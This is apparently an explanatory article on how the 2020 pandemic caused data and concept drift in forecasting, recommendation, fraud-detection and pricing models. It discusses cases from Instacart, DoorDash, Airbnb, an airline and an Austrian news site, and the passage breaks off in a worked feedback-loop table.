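# How the COVID-19 shock broke models trained on human behavioral data

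## What models of human behaviour assumed before 2020

Shops, banks and websites use machine-learning models to predict how much milk a store will sell on Friday, which film a subscriber will pick next, or whether the person typing in a card number owns the card. An algorithm adjusts each model using records of past behaviour until its outputs come close to what actually happened, and the company then applies the model to new cases. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread and governments closed shops, schools and borders, people changed what they bought and where they went within days. This abrupt change in behaviour and circumstances was the pandemic shock, and many models trained on earlier behaviour began to make large errors. An article published during the crisis by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists online retail, inventory management and fraud detection among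 the areas where predictions suffered.

### How three kinds of model learn from records

A demand forecaster estimates how many units of a product a store will sell on each coming day, using past sales, the calendar, the price and facts about the product and the store. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, built several such forecasters on a public dataset of 30,490 daily sales histories from ten Walmart stores in three American states, covering 2011 to 2016. The inputs include sales a given number of days earlier, averages over recent weeks, the day of the week and special events such as holidays. A single model learns from all the histories at once, so a pattern in the sales of one cereal can improve the forecast for another. Forecasts that are too high or too low both cost the store money, through spoiled food or empty shelves.

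A recommender uses the items a user has clicked on, watched or bought, often in order, to estimate the probability that the user will choose each item in the catalogue next. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BERT4Rec*, describe one built at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In training, the algorithm hides random items in a user's history and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps well. To make a recommendation, the model fills a blank added to the end of the history. Recommenders of this family compress the history into a list of numbers, which Sun and colleagues call a "representation of user's preference". That description is generous, because most of the data are clicks, which are easier to collect than ratings. *Large-Scale Sequential Learning for Recommender and Engineering Systems* (2022) cautions that users don't necessarily like the items they click on or dislike the ones they don't.

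A fraud detector estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent from details such as its amount and the terminal where it took place. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, worked with the payments firm Worldline on a detector that describes each payment by 32 numbers. Only about 0.2 percent of the payments were fraudulent. The system raised 100 alerts a day, investigators contacted the cardholders, and the answers became new training examples. It takes longer to find out whether the other payments were fraudulent. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at the travel site Booking.com, puts the delay at days to weeks when the company relies on notices from outside, such as those from card issuers.

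Models that predict ad clicks also rely on past behaviour. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, a 2014 paper from the company, found that inputs recording the history of the user or the ad mattered far more than any other kind.

All of these models assume that the future will resemble their training data. For fraud classifiers, Carcillo and colleagues state that the payments a model classifies in use must not differ significantly, as a population, from those it was trained on. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022) puts the assumption more loosely, as the principle that what happened in the past is likely to happen again. The assumption allows for regular change. Ice cream sells better in July, for example, and a model trained on several years of sales can account for that. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count such seasonal changes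 as drift, because they are part of the pattern.

### Data drift and concept drift

The assumption can fail in two ways. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is once the input is known. Data drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, so the mix of cases shifts but the outcomes for a given case are as likely as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now calls for a different prediction. The terminology is inconsistent. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists virtual drift, covariate drift and sampling shift among the other names for data drift, and real drift, concept shift and conditional change among those for concept drift.

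Suppose that in an ordinary week a card company sees 100 online grocery orders above $300, and 20 of them are fraudulent. A model fitted to such weeks gives every order of this kind a 20 percent chance of fraud. The company holds any payment with more than a 10 percent chance of fraud until someone checks it.

| Week | Large grocery orders | Fraudulent | True fraud rate | Model's estimate | Honest orders held back |
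|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 80 |
| Data drift | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| Concept drift | 100 | 2 | 2% | 20% | 98 |
| Both at once | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 20% | 980 |

In the week of data drift, large grocery orders become ten times as common and fraud among them rises in proportion. The model's estimate of how likely such an order is to be fraudulent is still correct, but the company needs enough staff to check 1,000 orders instead of 100. In the week of concept drift, the estimate is ten times too high because large grocery orders are now much less likely to be fraudulent.

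The last row is closest to what a lockdown would produce. Thieves make the same 20 attempts, but 900 more honest households order their food online. The model is then wrong about the thieves even though their behaviour has not changed.

Checking the inputs alone cannot distinguish the data-drift week from the week with both changes, since each shows 1,000 large grocery orders. Only the outcomes can, and they arrive late. The two weeks need opposite repairs, because the old records would train the model on the wrong rate after concept drift but are still true after pure data drift. In the latter case, *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) warns against the common remedy of resetting the model and retraining it from scratch, which discards examples that could still help.

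Data drift can do harm even when P(Y|X) does not change, because a model that is accurate on average may be poor on kinds of cases that were rare in its training data. If drift makes those cases the majority, errors grow. Which kind of drift has occurred also depends on what the company records. If the fraud model is given an extra input for whether a lockdown is in force, the fraud rate given *all* the inputs may be stable, and the concept drift becomes data drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) reports that one of the oldest uses of "virtual drift" was for this case, in which the data are incomplete but the underlying relationships have not changed. The extra input would not have helped in March 2020, because the old records contained no lockdowns to learn from.

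### Why slow change was manageable and sudden change was not

Researchers in the field already expected drift. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that buying habits evolve and that fraud researchers mostly diagnosed the problem passively, after the error rate had risen. The usual remedy was to retrain the model at intervals on newer data. The main decision was the length of the training window, the span of past data used to fit the model. According to Gama and colleagues, a model trained on a short window adapts to change faster than one trained on a long window, but performs worse in stable periods. A more gradual approach keeps all the records but gives older ones less weight.

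Regular retraining worked for slow change, and companies could often have done it less. Zanotti compared Walmart sales forecasting models retrained every week with models trained once and used unchanged for a year. For most of the models, going without retraining reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. The ranges the models gave around their forecasts worsened more clearly as retraining became less frequent. Zanotti attributes the small loss in accuracy to the lack of strong trends or concept drift in the demand data, so the finding applies only to calm years. Fraud detection models needed more frequent updates because thieves deliberately change their methods, but Tax and colleagues note that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain every day. Models still depend on historical data after the pandemic. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), which compares decision-tree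 models with several newer types, trains them on the sales that precede each test period.

One warning came from a model Google built in 2008 to estimate the spread of flu from search queries. It did well at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, and Google dropped it in 2015 after several attempts to fix it failed. Google has released few details, but CSET thinks the model failed because people had started searching differently, partly because of changes Google made to its own product.

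A sudden change in many behaviours at once is harder to handle, and retraining more often does not remove the difficulties. The first is that there are few examples of the new behaviour. As Gama and colleagues explain, a model that updates continuously but never deliberately forgets adapts only as new data dilute the old. With two years of daily sales in the window, the first four weeks of new behaviour make up less than 4 percent of the data. A company can speed up adaptation by giving recent records more weight, for example by halving a record's weight for every four weeks of age. The newest four weeks then carry about half of the total weight, but a sale from the same week last year counts for about one eight-thousandth of a sale today, so the model retains almost no information about seasonal patterns.

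A shock can also change many inputs at once. In an ordinary year, a retailer might change some prices while customers' working hours, travel and school runs stay the same, which makes the effect of the prices easier to see. If all of these change in the same fortnight, the retailer cannot tell from its records which change had which effect, however many records it has. Systems that detect unusual behaviour have a related problem. They flag whatever differs from past behaviour, so when honest customers all change their habits, investigators get a large number of false alarms. Tax and colleagues name COVID-19 as an event likely to have this effect.

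Some changes recur, as fashions do, and certain algorithms can reuse what they learned the last time. But no retailer had digital sales records from an earlier lockdown. In the first weeks, a week of empty pasta shelves could have been true drift, which calls for a new model, or a one-off deviation, which calls for leaving the model alone. Gama and colleagues count telling the two apart among the basic challenges.

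### Preferences, beliefs and circumstances

The models described so far treat behaviour as a pattern to predict. Judging whether people's values changed in 2020 requires a distinction that none of these models had to make. A person's choices depend on preferences, beliefs and circumstances. Preferences are how the person ranks the options, given their beliefs about them. Beliefs are what the person takes to be true about the options and their consequences. Circumstances are the options, prices, rules, risks and information the person faces.

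Someone who ate out every Friday in 2019 and stopped in April 2020 may have done so because the restaurant closed, because they came to think that eating indoors was dangerous even though it was still open, or because they found that they liked cooking at home. The card company's records show the same Friday without a restaurant bill in each case, and a model that predicts another such Friday will be right whichever reason is true.

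Before 2020 this ignorance did little harm, because a model can predict behaviour from a reliable sign that isn't a cause. CSET gives the example of shopping algorithms that treat large purchases of unscented lotion as an indicator of pregnancy. The field's own examples don't clearly separate changes in taste from changes in situation, but this doesn't harm the predictions. Sun and colleagues illustrate changing interests with a customer who buys controllers soon after buying a Nintendo Switch, and who would not otherwise buy them. That customer may have the same tastes as a week earlier but now owns a console. Gama and colleagues illustrate concept drift with a reader of property news who buys a home and moves on from articles about houses to articles about holiday homes. The change in the reader's situation is enough to explain the new behaviour.

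Separating people's preferences from their beliefs using only their choices is a hard formal problem, and it is harder when nobody has recorded which options each person had, as in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2026). A small example from the economist Charles Manski shows how different combinations of preferences and beliefs can lead to the same choice. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with another player, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) combines two sets of preferences, one selfish and one fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six combinations lead to an even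 split. With $100 at stake, a selfish proposer who thinks that an offer of $40 has a 40 percent chance of success, an offer of $50 a 50 percent chance and so on will offer $50, because that earns the proposer $25 on average, while offering $40 earns $24.

A model trained on these games would predict the even splits very well without distinguishing fair-minded proposers from selfish ones who were being careful. If one rule changed so that the second player had to accept any offer, then under the preferences Manski wrote down, the fair-minded proposer would still offer $50 and the selfish one would offer nothing.

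## Spring 2020: predictions about shopping and travel fail

In the week of 12 to 18 April 2020, the ten most common searches on Amazon.com were all for toilet paper, paper towels, hand sanitizer, disinfectants or face masks. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego, the usual top searches, had dropped out within a few days. Heaven's May 2020 MIT Technology Review article, *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, traces the change to the end of February, when pandemic products filled the top ten in several countries in less than a week. Searches for them peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. The data came from Nozzle, a London consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising.

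Much of the article relies on companies that sell AI systems or advice about them, and they disagreed about how serious the problems were. Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy, told Heaven that automation was "in tailspin". Others said their systems were still just about working, with occasional manual corrections. Alarm brings business to consultancies that repair models, while vendors benefit from calm, so neither assessment is worth much without figures, which few of the cases include. Pactera Edge's examples included an unnamed supplier of sauces to Indian retailers, whose inventory system failed when bulk orders arrived on a scale not found in its training data.

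Independent evidence from retail is scarce. In *Post-script*, an update to their review of retail forecasting, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022) looked for published research on how the pandemic affected forecasting at individual retailers and found none. They suspect the retailers' forecasters were too busy to work with academics.

Gizmodo reported that Amazon ran short of bottled water and toilet paper in March, and that one- and two-day deliveries arrived several days late. Walmart's forecasting software also went wrong, according to The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains* (2020). H-E-B, a Texas grocer used to hurricanes and floods, thought it understood what was coming but did not foresee the run on toilet paper, according to *Revisiting AI's role in retail* from NRF, the American retail trade association. During the pandemic, people stayed home instead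 of leaving as they do to escape a hurricane.

The lockdowns broke many of the correlations that these forecasts depend on. David Cox, the IBM director of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, gave Gizmodo the example of a model that uses how often people eat out to predict where they buy groceries. That input is useless once hardly anyone eats out. Other inputs became more important. Nozzle's chief executive told Heaven that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an ad would buy the product.

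Amazon's own actions also affected the sales data. It normally favours sellers who use its warehouses, but that spring it appeared to promote sellers who made their own deliveries, to reduce the load on the warehouses. If a seller's sales fell in April, the cause might have been a lower place in the search results rather than a loss of customers.

### Instacart's missing groceries

The fullest figures come from Instacart, an American company whose customers use an app to order groceries, which Instacart shoppers then collect from local stores. The company does not control the stores' stock, so it uses a model to estimate the probability that each item will be on the shelf at a given store when the shopper arrives. The model is trained on shoppers' records of which ordered items they found and which they did not. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement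 in advance.

From mid-March the estimates became much less reliable. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the metric Instacart used to judge them fell from 93 percent to 61 percent and had recovered to about 85 percent by early June. The wording does not make clear whether this metric is the share of predictions that were correct or the share of ordered items that shoppers found. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, chief technology officer Mark Schaaf described a drop of nearly 30 percent in ordered items found, which suggests the latter. The difference matters because emptier shelves can lower the share of items found even if every probability is correct.

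Customers who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were stockpiling it, along with wipes, eggs and cheese. Orders were up 500 percent on the year before, and the average basket grew by more than 35 percent in a month. According to a later Instacart engineering post, disrupted supply chains and labour shortages also made stock levels fluctuate quickly.

One remedy was to keep the model and adjust how high an item's predicted probability of being in stock must be before Instacart's app offers it for sale. Raising this threshold increases the found rate, the share of ordered items that shoppers find, but it narrows customers' selection by hiding some items that are on the shelf.

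Suppose a store has 1,000 equally popular products. The model gives 400 of them a 95 percent chance of being in stock, 300 an 80 percent chance and 300 a 50 percent chance. If the app shows only products scored at 80 percent or higher, customers see 700 products and shoppers find 89 percent of the items ordered. Then stocks run down, so that products scored at 95 percent are there only 80 percent of the time and products scored at 80 percent only half the time, and the found rate drops to 67 percent. Raising the threshold to 95 percent immediately brings the found rate back up to 80 percent without correcting the model's probabilities, but customers now see only 400 products, and half of the 300 newly hidden products are in the store.

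Retraining during a crisis was difficult, so Instacart built a system of such thresholds that varied by retailer, place and kind of product. The company had a commercial reason to protect the found rate. In its own research, customers whose orders arrived complete were twice as likely to order again as customers with a low found rate, and the effect was larger for new customers.

These figures are a poor measure of tastes. A household that spends all day at home uses more of its own toilet paper. A customer who expects other people to hoard it buys extra while it is still available. A warehouse that is short of staff delivers it late. In each case the shopper marks toilet paper "not found", even though customers' preference for it has not increased since February.

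The records also leave out people who wanted something and could not get it. In early April, Instacart's app dropped baking yeast from search results where the model predicted the store would have none, so customers could not order it and the order data understated demand. Fildes and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary shops, where a day of zero sales could mean a closed store or an empty shelf. Forecasters had to mark such days, and the panic buying before them, as uninformative. Even sales that reflected demand could distort forecasts. Promotions on staples such as olive oil had enormous effects early in the pandemic, probably because people were stocking up, and a model trained on those sales would overestimate the effect of the next promotion.

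### How much old data to keep

Instacart fixed its model mainly by shortening the training window. Vanian reports that the window went from several weeks of data to at most ten days, while Schaaf reports that it went from 30 days to a week, and sometimes three days. Instacart also began running the model every hour instead of every three hours, which applied it to newer information without retraining it, and engineers adjusted the settings that control how it learns. Sharath Rao, the company's director of machine learning, said that choosing a window meant trading off the volume of data against its freshness.

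A single product illustrates the trade-off. Suppose shoppers look for one brand of flour at one store twice a day. They found it 90 percent of the time until ten days ago and have found it 40 percent of the time since. An average over the past 30 days gives about 73 percent, which is 33 points too high, and sending more shoppers would not correct it. An average over ten days doesn't have this bias, but it rests on only 20 attempts. The typical error from chance is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of attempts. That is 11 points for ten days, and 20 points for three days with six attempts. A model that combines many stores and products has less noise, but the trade-off remains.

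Google Maps, like Instacart, began to rely more on recent data. To predict the traffic a driver will meet half an hour into a journey, it combines current speeds with the usual pattern for each road. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, gives the example of a Californian freeway where cars normally travel at 65 miles an hour early in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. If commuters stay at home and the road is clear at five o'clock, a forecast based on the usual pattern will allow half an hour or more for a ten-mile stretch that takes nine minutes. Worldwide traffic fell by up to 50 percent when the lockdowns started. Google then changed its models to prioritize patterns from the previous two to four weeks and give less weight to anything older.

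Lau does not report how large the errors became. According to the post, arrival times have been "consistently accurate for over 97% of trips", but Lau does not define "accurate" or say whether the figure includes spring 2020. Current speeds presumably limited the errors, since they would have shown an empty road as empty whatever the historical pattern.

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, forecasts orders for each region and half-hour so that enough drivers are available. As restaurants closed their dining rooms, its existing model severely underpredicted demand, then partly recovered without any redesign. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, attributes the failure to the model having learned that people eat out more from March to May. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the eight-week training window, which contains no earlier spring.

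Cai expected the new model to do better with fewer records from before the pandemic or from its chaotic first weeks. Neither change helped, and some versions did worse. Extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved the forecasts significantly. In a three-week test, the new model stayed within DoorDash's target range 95 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the old one. Cai had also made other changes, such as giving the model the day of the week and the distance from mealtimes directly, so the improvement over the old model can't be credited to the longer window alone.

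The two companies were probably both right. DoorDash's model takes recent demand as an input, including the number of orders a few days earlier, so a jump in demand affects the forecast even if most of the training data are old. A year of records still helps it learn how orders vary between lunch and dinner or Tuesday and Saturday. A month-old record that flour was on the shelf is much less useful to Instacart. Cai also had months of pandemic data by the summer, while Instacart's engineers had almost none in March.

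### Flights and holiday lets

In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what kind of drift had affected a model that an international airline used in pricing optional additions to a ticket. The model estimated the probability that a customer would buy the extra. Its developers trained it on data from March to December 2019 and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen buyer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer. The AUC fell from 75 percent in training to 50 percent in use, which is no better than chance. The developers had tested the model thoroughly beforehand on held-back data, but that data came from the same pre-pandemic period.

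One input, the number of days between the booking request and the flight, had visibly shifted. Garg and colleagues used this and four other inputs (length of stay, group size, flight duration and whether the ticket was one-way) to compare requests from before March 2020 with later ones in two ways. The first method searches for groups of new requests with values that would be unusual among the old ones. It can detect a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, without purchase records. The second, a causal forest, treats the pandemic like a medical treatment and estimates how much it changed the probability of a purchase for customers with the same inputs. This is a change in P(Y|X), so detecting it requires purchase records from the new period. Garg and colleagues used records from March to August 2020 to train the forest and tested it on September.

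Garg and colleagues found significant shifts in all five inputs and a change in the probability of purchase, so the airline had both data drift and concept drift. Customers were booking closer to departure, travelling alone and buying one-way tickets. The shift towards shorter stays reflects the one-way tickets, which count as stays of zero days in the data. Flights were also shorter, which the researchers attribute to the airline's decision to operate shorter routes.

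The evidence that the model failed is stronger than the evidence about why. The study's estimates of the share of customers who had shifted, 26 percent by one method and 23 percent by the other, come from simulated data. For the real airline, the study provides graphs but no percentages. The causal forest compares one period with another, so it cannot separate the pandemic's effect on customers from the effect of any changes the airline made in the same months. Deepair, a company that employs one of the researchers, helped fund the work.

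Changes in the time between booking and travel also disrupted forecasting at Airbnb, the home rental company. Its forecasters need to predict when bookings will become stays, because that determines when revenue arrives. Katz explains in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that the old models treated the number of bookings and their timing as a single process. In 2020 both changed at once. When a region reopened, people booked trips for the following week. When a new variant of the virus appeared, last-minute bookings dropped off while people kept booking trips far in the future. Cancellations also rose, and the models could not separate the effects of these changes.

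A change in when guests book can alone cause a forecasting error. *Lead Times in Flux* (Katz, Savage and Coles, 2025) illustrates this by applying the pickup method, a simple hotel forecasting technique, to an imaginary town. In the previous year, 69 percent of the bookings for a certain date had come in by a given point. This year, 723 have come in by the same point, so the method divides 723 by 0.69 and forecasts about 1,050 bookings. But more guests are booking late this year, so the 723 are only 60 percent of the true total of 1,200, and the forecast is about an eighth too low. A manager watching the average gap between booking and stay might miss the problem, since the mean changes by less than 4 percent and the median does not change.

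Katz and colleagues measured real shifts in booking lead times by calculating what share of nights would have to move to a different lead time to restore the 2018 pattern. For international stays in Boston, the typical monthly figure rose from 5 percent in 2019 to 34 percent in 2020. For domestic stays in San Francisco, it rose from 3 percent to 11 percent. No single correction would have fixed both shifts, because the median lead time for international stays rose by at least 20 percent in all four American cities they studied, while for domestic stays in San Francisco it fell by 11 percent.

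The models' forecast ranges were also too narrow. Katz evaluated a model of booking lead times that made no allowance for a sudden break, and found that from July 2020 to March 2021, ranges that should have contained the outcome 80 percent of the time did so only about 54 percent of the time. Airbnb's forecasts for destinations with little history borrowed information from destinations that had behaved similarly in the past, but those destinations then recovered at different speeds. Refitting the model on recent data during the recovery still left its error at about three times the pre-pandemic level, according to Katz's *How we knew COVID was over*.

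### Systems that held up

Some systems still worked well. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) reports that day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in California had a smaller average error in 2020 than in 2019, although errors grew in Florida and New York. Featurespace, which makes software to detect credit card fraud, told Heaven that its system had not been affected much because most people were doing less of what they had done before. Its engineers only had to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools.

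In other companies, employees made up for the software's mistakes. Fortune (2020) described a business whose security software flagged a surge in genuine transactions as an attack and moved to block them, until staff intervened. At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, thousands of stylists already reviewed the algorithms' suggestions and decided what to send each customer. In one quarter of 2020, the company's sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350 percent. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the stylists had to anticipate what customers would want because the algorithms were out of date. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* describes the pandemic's effect on demand for clothes to wear at home as nearly impossible to foresee.

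People who had always preferred leggings at home and suits at the office would have produced the same sales figures once the office closed, so the surge doesn't prove the shift in customers' preferences that Pressman describes.

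## Recommendations during the lockdowns

Recommenders are harder to study in a crisis than sales forecasts, because recommendations are meant to influence what people choose. The clicks of April 2020 depended partly on what readers and shoppers wanted and partly on what each website showed them. A sales forecast affects whether a shop has clothes in stock, but it has little influence on which clothes people want.

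A sequence recommender treats a visit as an ordered list of clicks. Suppose a reader of a news site has opened an article about school closures, then one about masks, then one about border checks. BERT4Rec, the Alibaba model described earlier, predicts the next click from each article and its place in the list, giving more weight to the earlier clicks that matter most for the prediction. The site can then display the ten most probable articles, and the one the reader clicks becomes training data.

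*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the algorithm affects what behaviour it observes, and those observations then change the algorithm. In a record of clicks alone, an article that the site never displayed looks the same as one that every reader saw and ignored.

### An Austrian newspaper, before and during the pandemic

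Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, examined how the pandemic affected the Austrian news outlet STANDARD and a recommender trained on its readers' clicks. They collected about 142,000 articles and 42 million reader comments from January 2019 to July 2021, and divided them into a pre-pandemic period and three waves of infection. The most common article keyword changed from "Auto" (German for "car") in 2019 to "Coronavirus" in the first wave, which editors attached to 3,104 articles. Readers wrote many more comments from the first wave onwards, and the total stayed high even as comments on pandemic articles declined from their peak.

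Training BERT4Rec takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers used one week from each period. The three pandemic weeks came just before cases peaked in each wave, and the pre-pandemic week was exactly a year before the second of these. They kept only readers with more than five clicks, and at most the last 50 clicks of each session. For each week, they trained a separate model on 80 percent of the data, used 10 percent to decide when to stop training, and tested the model on the remaining 10 percent.

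| | 7–13 Nov 2019 | 22–28 Mar 2020 | 7–13 Nov 2020 | 26 Mar–1 Apr 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1.16 million | 1.85 million | 1.97 million | 1.61 million |
| Clicks in the model's data | 8.7 million | 12.1 million | 14.0 million | 11.8 million |
| Clicks per session | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Different articles clicked | 50,132 | 41,607 | 50,663 | 44,246 |
| Clicks per article | 173 | 290 | 277 | 266 |
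| Next article in the top ten | 27.7% | 37.4% | 37.9% | 38.2% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.168 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Keyword similarity | 0.006 | 0.080 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

Traffic grew by more than the table shows. In the unfiltered data, clicks on articles rose from 13.7 million in one week of November 2019 to 36.4 million in the same week of 2020. Pandemic articles received 44 percent of the clicks in the 2020 week. According to Kolb and colleagues, they had received nearly all clicks in March 2020. The filters removed much of the extra traffic, so that part must have come from occasional readers or very long sessions.

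The model became more accurate: the article a reader opened next was among its ten suggestions in 28 percent of the tests in November 2019 and 37 percent in March 2020. The mean reciprocal rank also accounts for the order of the suggestions. Each test scores 1 if the right article is first on the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if it is missing, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

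This doesn't contradict the failures of other models that spring, because the researchers trained and tested each BERT4Rec model on the same week of data. The March 2020 model had therefore already learned from lockdown clicks. Nobody tested the November 2019 model on those clicks, and for news that test would have limited use. BERT4Rec can only suggest articles that appear in its training data, so the November model could not have recommended anything published in March. For the same reason, a news site has to keep retraining such a model even in quiet times.

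Accuracy probably rose because readers made more clicks on fewer articles in the first wave, and the next click is easier to guess when everyone is reading the same things. Clicks per article stayed high in the later waves, and so did accuracy. The model also had 39 percent more clicks to learn from in March 2020 than in November 2019. The study does not compare the model with a simple rule, such as always suggesting the week's ten most-read articles, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the concentration of clicks alone.

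Kolb and colleagues measured how similar the recommended articles were to each other. For each pair of articles in a list of ten, they divided the number of keywords the two shared by the number of different keywords in the two combined. The average in March 2020 was about fourteen times as high as before the pandemic. It then fell, but in spring 2021 it was still more than double the pre-pandemic level. The researchers interpret this as a filter bubble, in which people mostly see stories that support their own views.

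A change in the news could produce the same figures. Suppose every article has five keywords, and the only keyword that any of the ten recommended articles share is "coronavirus". If two of the articles have it, the average similarity is 0.002. If nine have it, 36 of the 45 pairs share one of their nine distinct keywords, and the average is 0.089, close to the real figure for March 2020. A recommender that only matched the mix of articles people were already reading would show this increase. Keywords also don't measure opinions, since an article in favor of a lockdown and one against it can both have the keyword "coronavirus".

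The study shows that a recommender trained on clicks from a week dominated by one subject will suggest a less varied list, at least for this model and this newspaper. It can't show how a deployed system affected its readers, because the researchers computed the recommendations afterwards from stored clicks and no reader saw them.

### Old models and new routines

A system trained before March 2020 and left unchanged would give a better idea of the damage. *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on a related task, predicting the next place a person will visit. The researchers used phone locations from Boston, New York and Seattle, and divided each city into rectangles of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres. One model based its predictions on the person's own past trips, and another on the trips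 of everyone who had set out from the same rectangle. The researchers trained both on pre-pandemic movements and tested them month by month until August, counting a prediction as correct if the right place was among the model's top five.

In Boston, the accuracy of the individual model fell from 49 percent in the first month of the pandemic to 26 percent in the last month of the test, while that of the collective model fell only from 63 to 62 percent. Across the three cities, the individual model lost 44 percent of its accuracy over these months and the collective model less than 5 percent. The collective model was just as old, so its steady accuracy suggests that many of people's new destinations were places others in the city had already been visiting. A third model, which relied more on other people's trips where a person's own had been irregular, was more accurate than both in every month.

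The pandemic may not explain all of the individual model's decline. Personal histories go out of date in any year as people move house or change jobs, and Bontorin and colleagues do not report the same test for 2019. They also excluded days with fewer than four recorded stops, which during a lockdown must leave out many people who stayed at home.

Recommenders often use the time and the day of the week to predict what people want, but routines changed during the lockdowns. Spotify (2020) told shareholders in April 2020 that morning routines had changed and that "Every day now looks like the weekend". Listening in cars fell, the audience on televisions and game consoles grew by more than 50 percent, and people searched more for "chill" and "instrumental". *Understanding the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Transportation-related Behaviors* (2022) found that users of Baidu Maps in mainland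 China, who had mostly visited venues at weekends in early 2018 and 2019, went out more on Wednesdays and Thursdays in early 2020. A recommender that had learned to offer a news podcast at eight on a Tuesday morning, or a restaurant on a Saturday, would have been relying on outdated routines. Neither source reports whether any recommender made such mistakes.

Listeners' choice of music also changed. *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration* (Kim, Askin and Evans, 2023) studied the complete listening histories of 44,794 users of the streaming service Deezer in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. It represented each song as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for songs played in similar sessions, and measured how far each user's monthly average was from their average over the previous six months. This distance jumped in March and April 2020, and again after many countries reopened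 in May and June.

To separate the effect of lockdown from other events that spring, Kim and colleagues compared South Africa, which imposed a strict national lockdown on 26 March, with Australia, which had similar musical tastes and milder rules. The distance grew by 0.023 more in South Africa, a small but statistically clear effect on a scale where 0 means no change and values close to 1 mean entirely different music. The researchers describe this as a change in preferences, but the measure counts every song played, whether the listener looked for it or Deezer suggested it. Someone who no longer drives to work may also play less of one kind of music without liking it any less.

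### Rules added by hand

In *I Know What You Did Next Summer*, Goldenberg, Mizrachi and colleagues (2021), who built destination recommendation systems at Booking.com, describe how the company responded to closed borders. In a small Greek village that is popular in summer, the season's reservations shifted by almost two months in 2020 compared with the previous two years. Booking.com retrained its model on destinations within a fixed maximum distance and restricted its recommendations to the customer's own country. Goldenberg and colleagues give no accuracy figures from before or after the change.

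The rule was sensible while people could not cross borders, and it matched what travellers were doing. *Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Inbound Tourism Demand* (2026) found that the share of Airbnb bookings made from within the same region surged, while the share from long-haul markets fell. But if a site recommends only domestic trips, some customers will click on them because nothing else is on offer, and a model that later learns from those clicks may overestimate how much people like holidays near home.

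The best-known claim about a recommender in this period is that Amazon's began to favour sellers who shipped their own goods. It comes from Heaven's article, and The Batch, an AI newsletter, repeated it with the words "seems to be". The claim is based on observation from outside the company, which can't show why the ranking changed, so any explanation is a guess. Amazon may have altered the ranking on purpose to relieve its warehouses, or the algorithm may have shifted without intervention, if it had learned that customers buy from whoever delivers soonest and Amazon's own deliveries were running late.

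There are few published measurements of how well live recommenders worked before and after March 2020. The airline model that Garg and colleagues studied was in use and its accuracy collapsed, but it predicted purchases for a pricing system and was not a recommender. The companies that run recommenders own the data. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that researchers often study feedback loops in simulations because access to that data is limited, observation periods are short and reproducibility is poor.

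### How a passing interest could stay in the recommendations

A small example shows why the feedback matters after a crisis. Suppose a news site displays 1,000 recommendations a week, split between pandemic articles and other news. Each week the site gives pandemic articles the same share of recommendations as they had of the previous week's clicks. Readers normally click on 10 percent of the articles they see, whatever the subject. For three weeks of crisis they click on 40 percent of the pandemic articles, and then they return to 10 percent.

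| Week | Pandemic articles shown | Chance of a click on each | Pandemic clicks | Other clicks | Pandemic share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Crisis, week 1 | 100 | 40% | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Crisis, week 2 | 308 | 40% | 123 | 69 | 64% |
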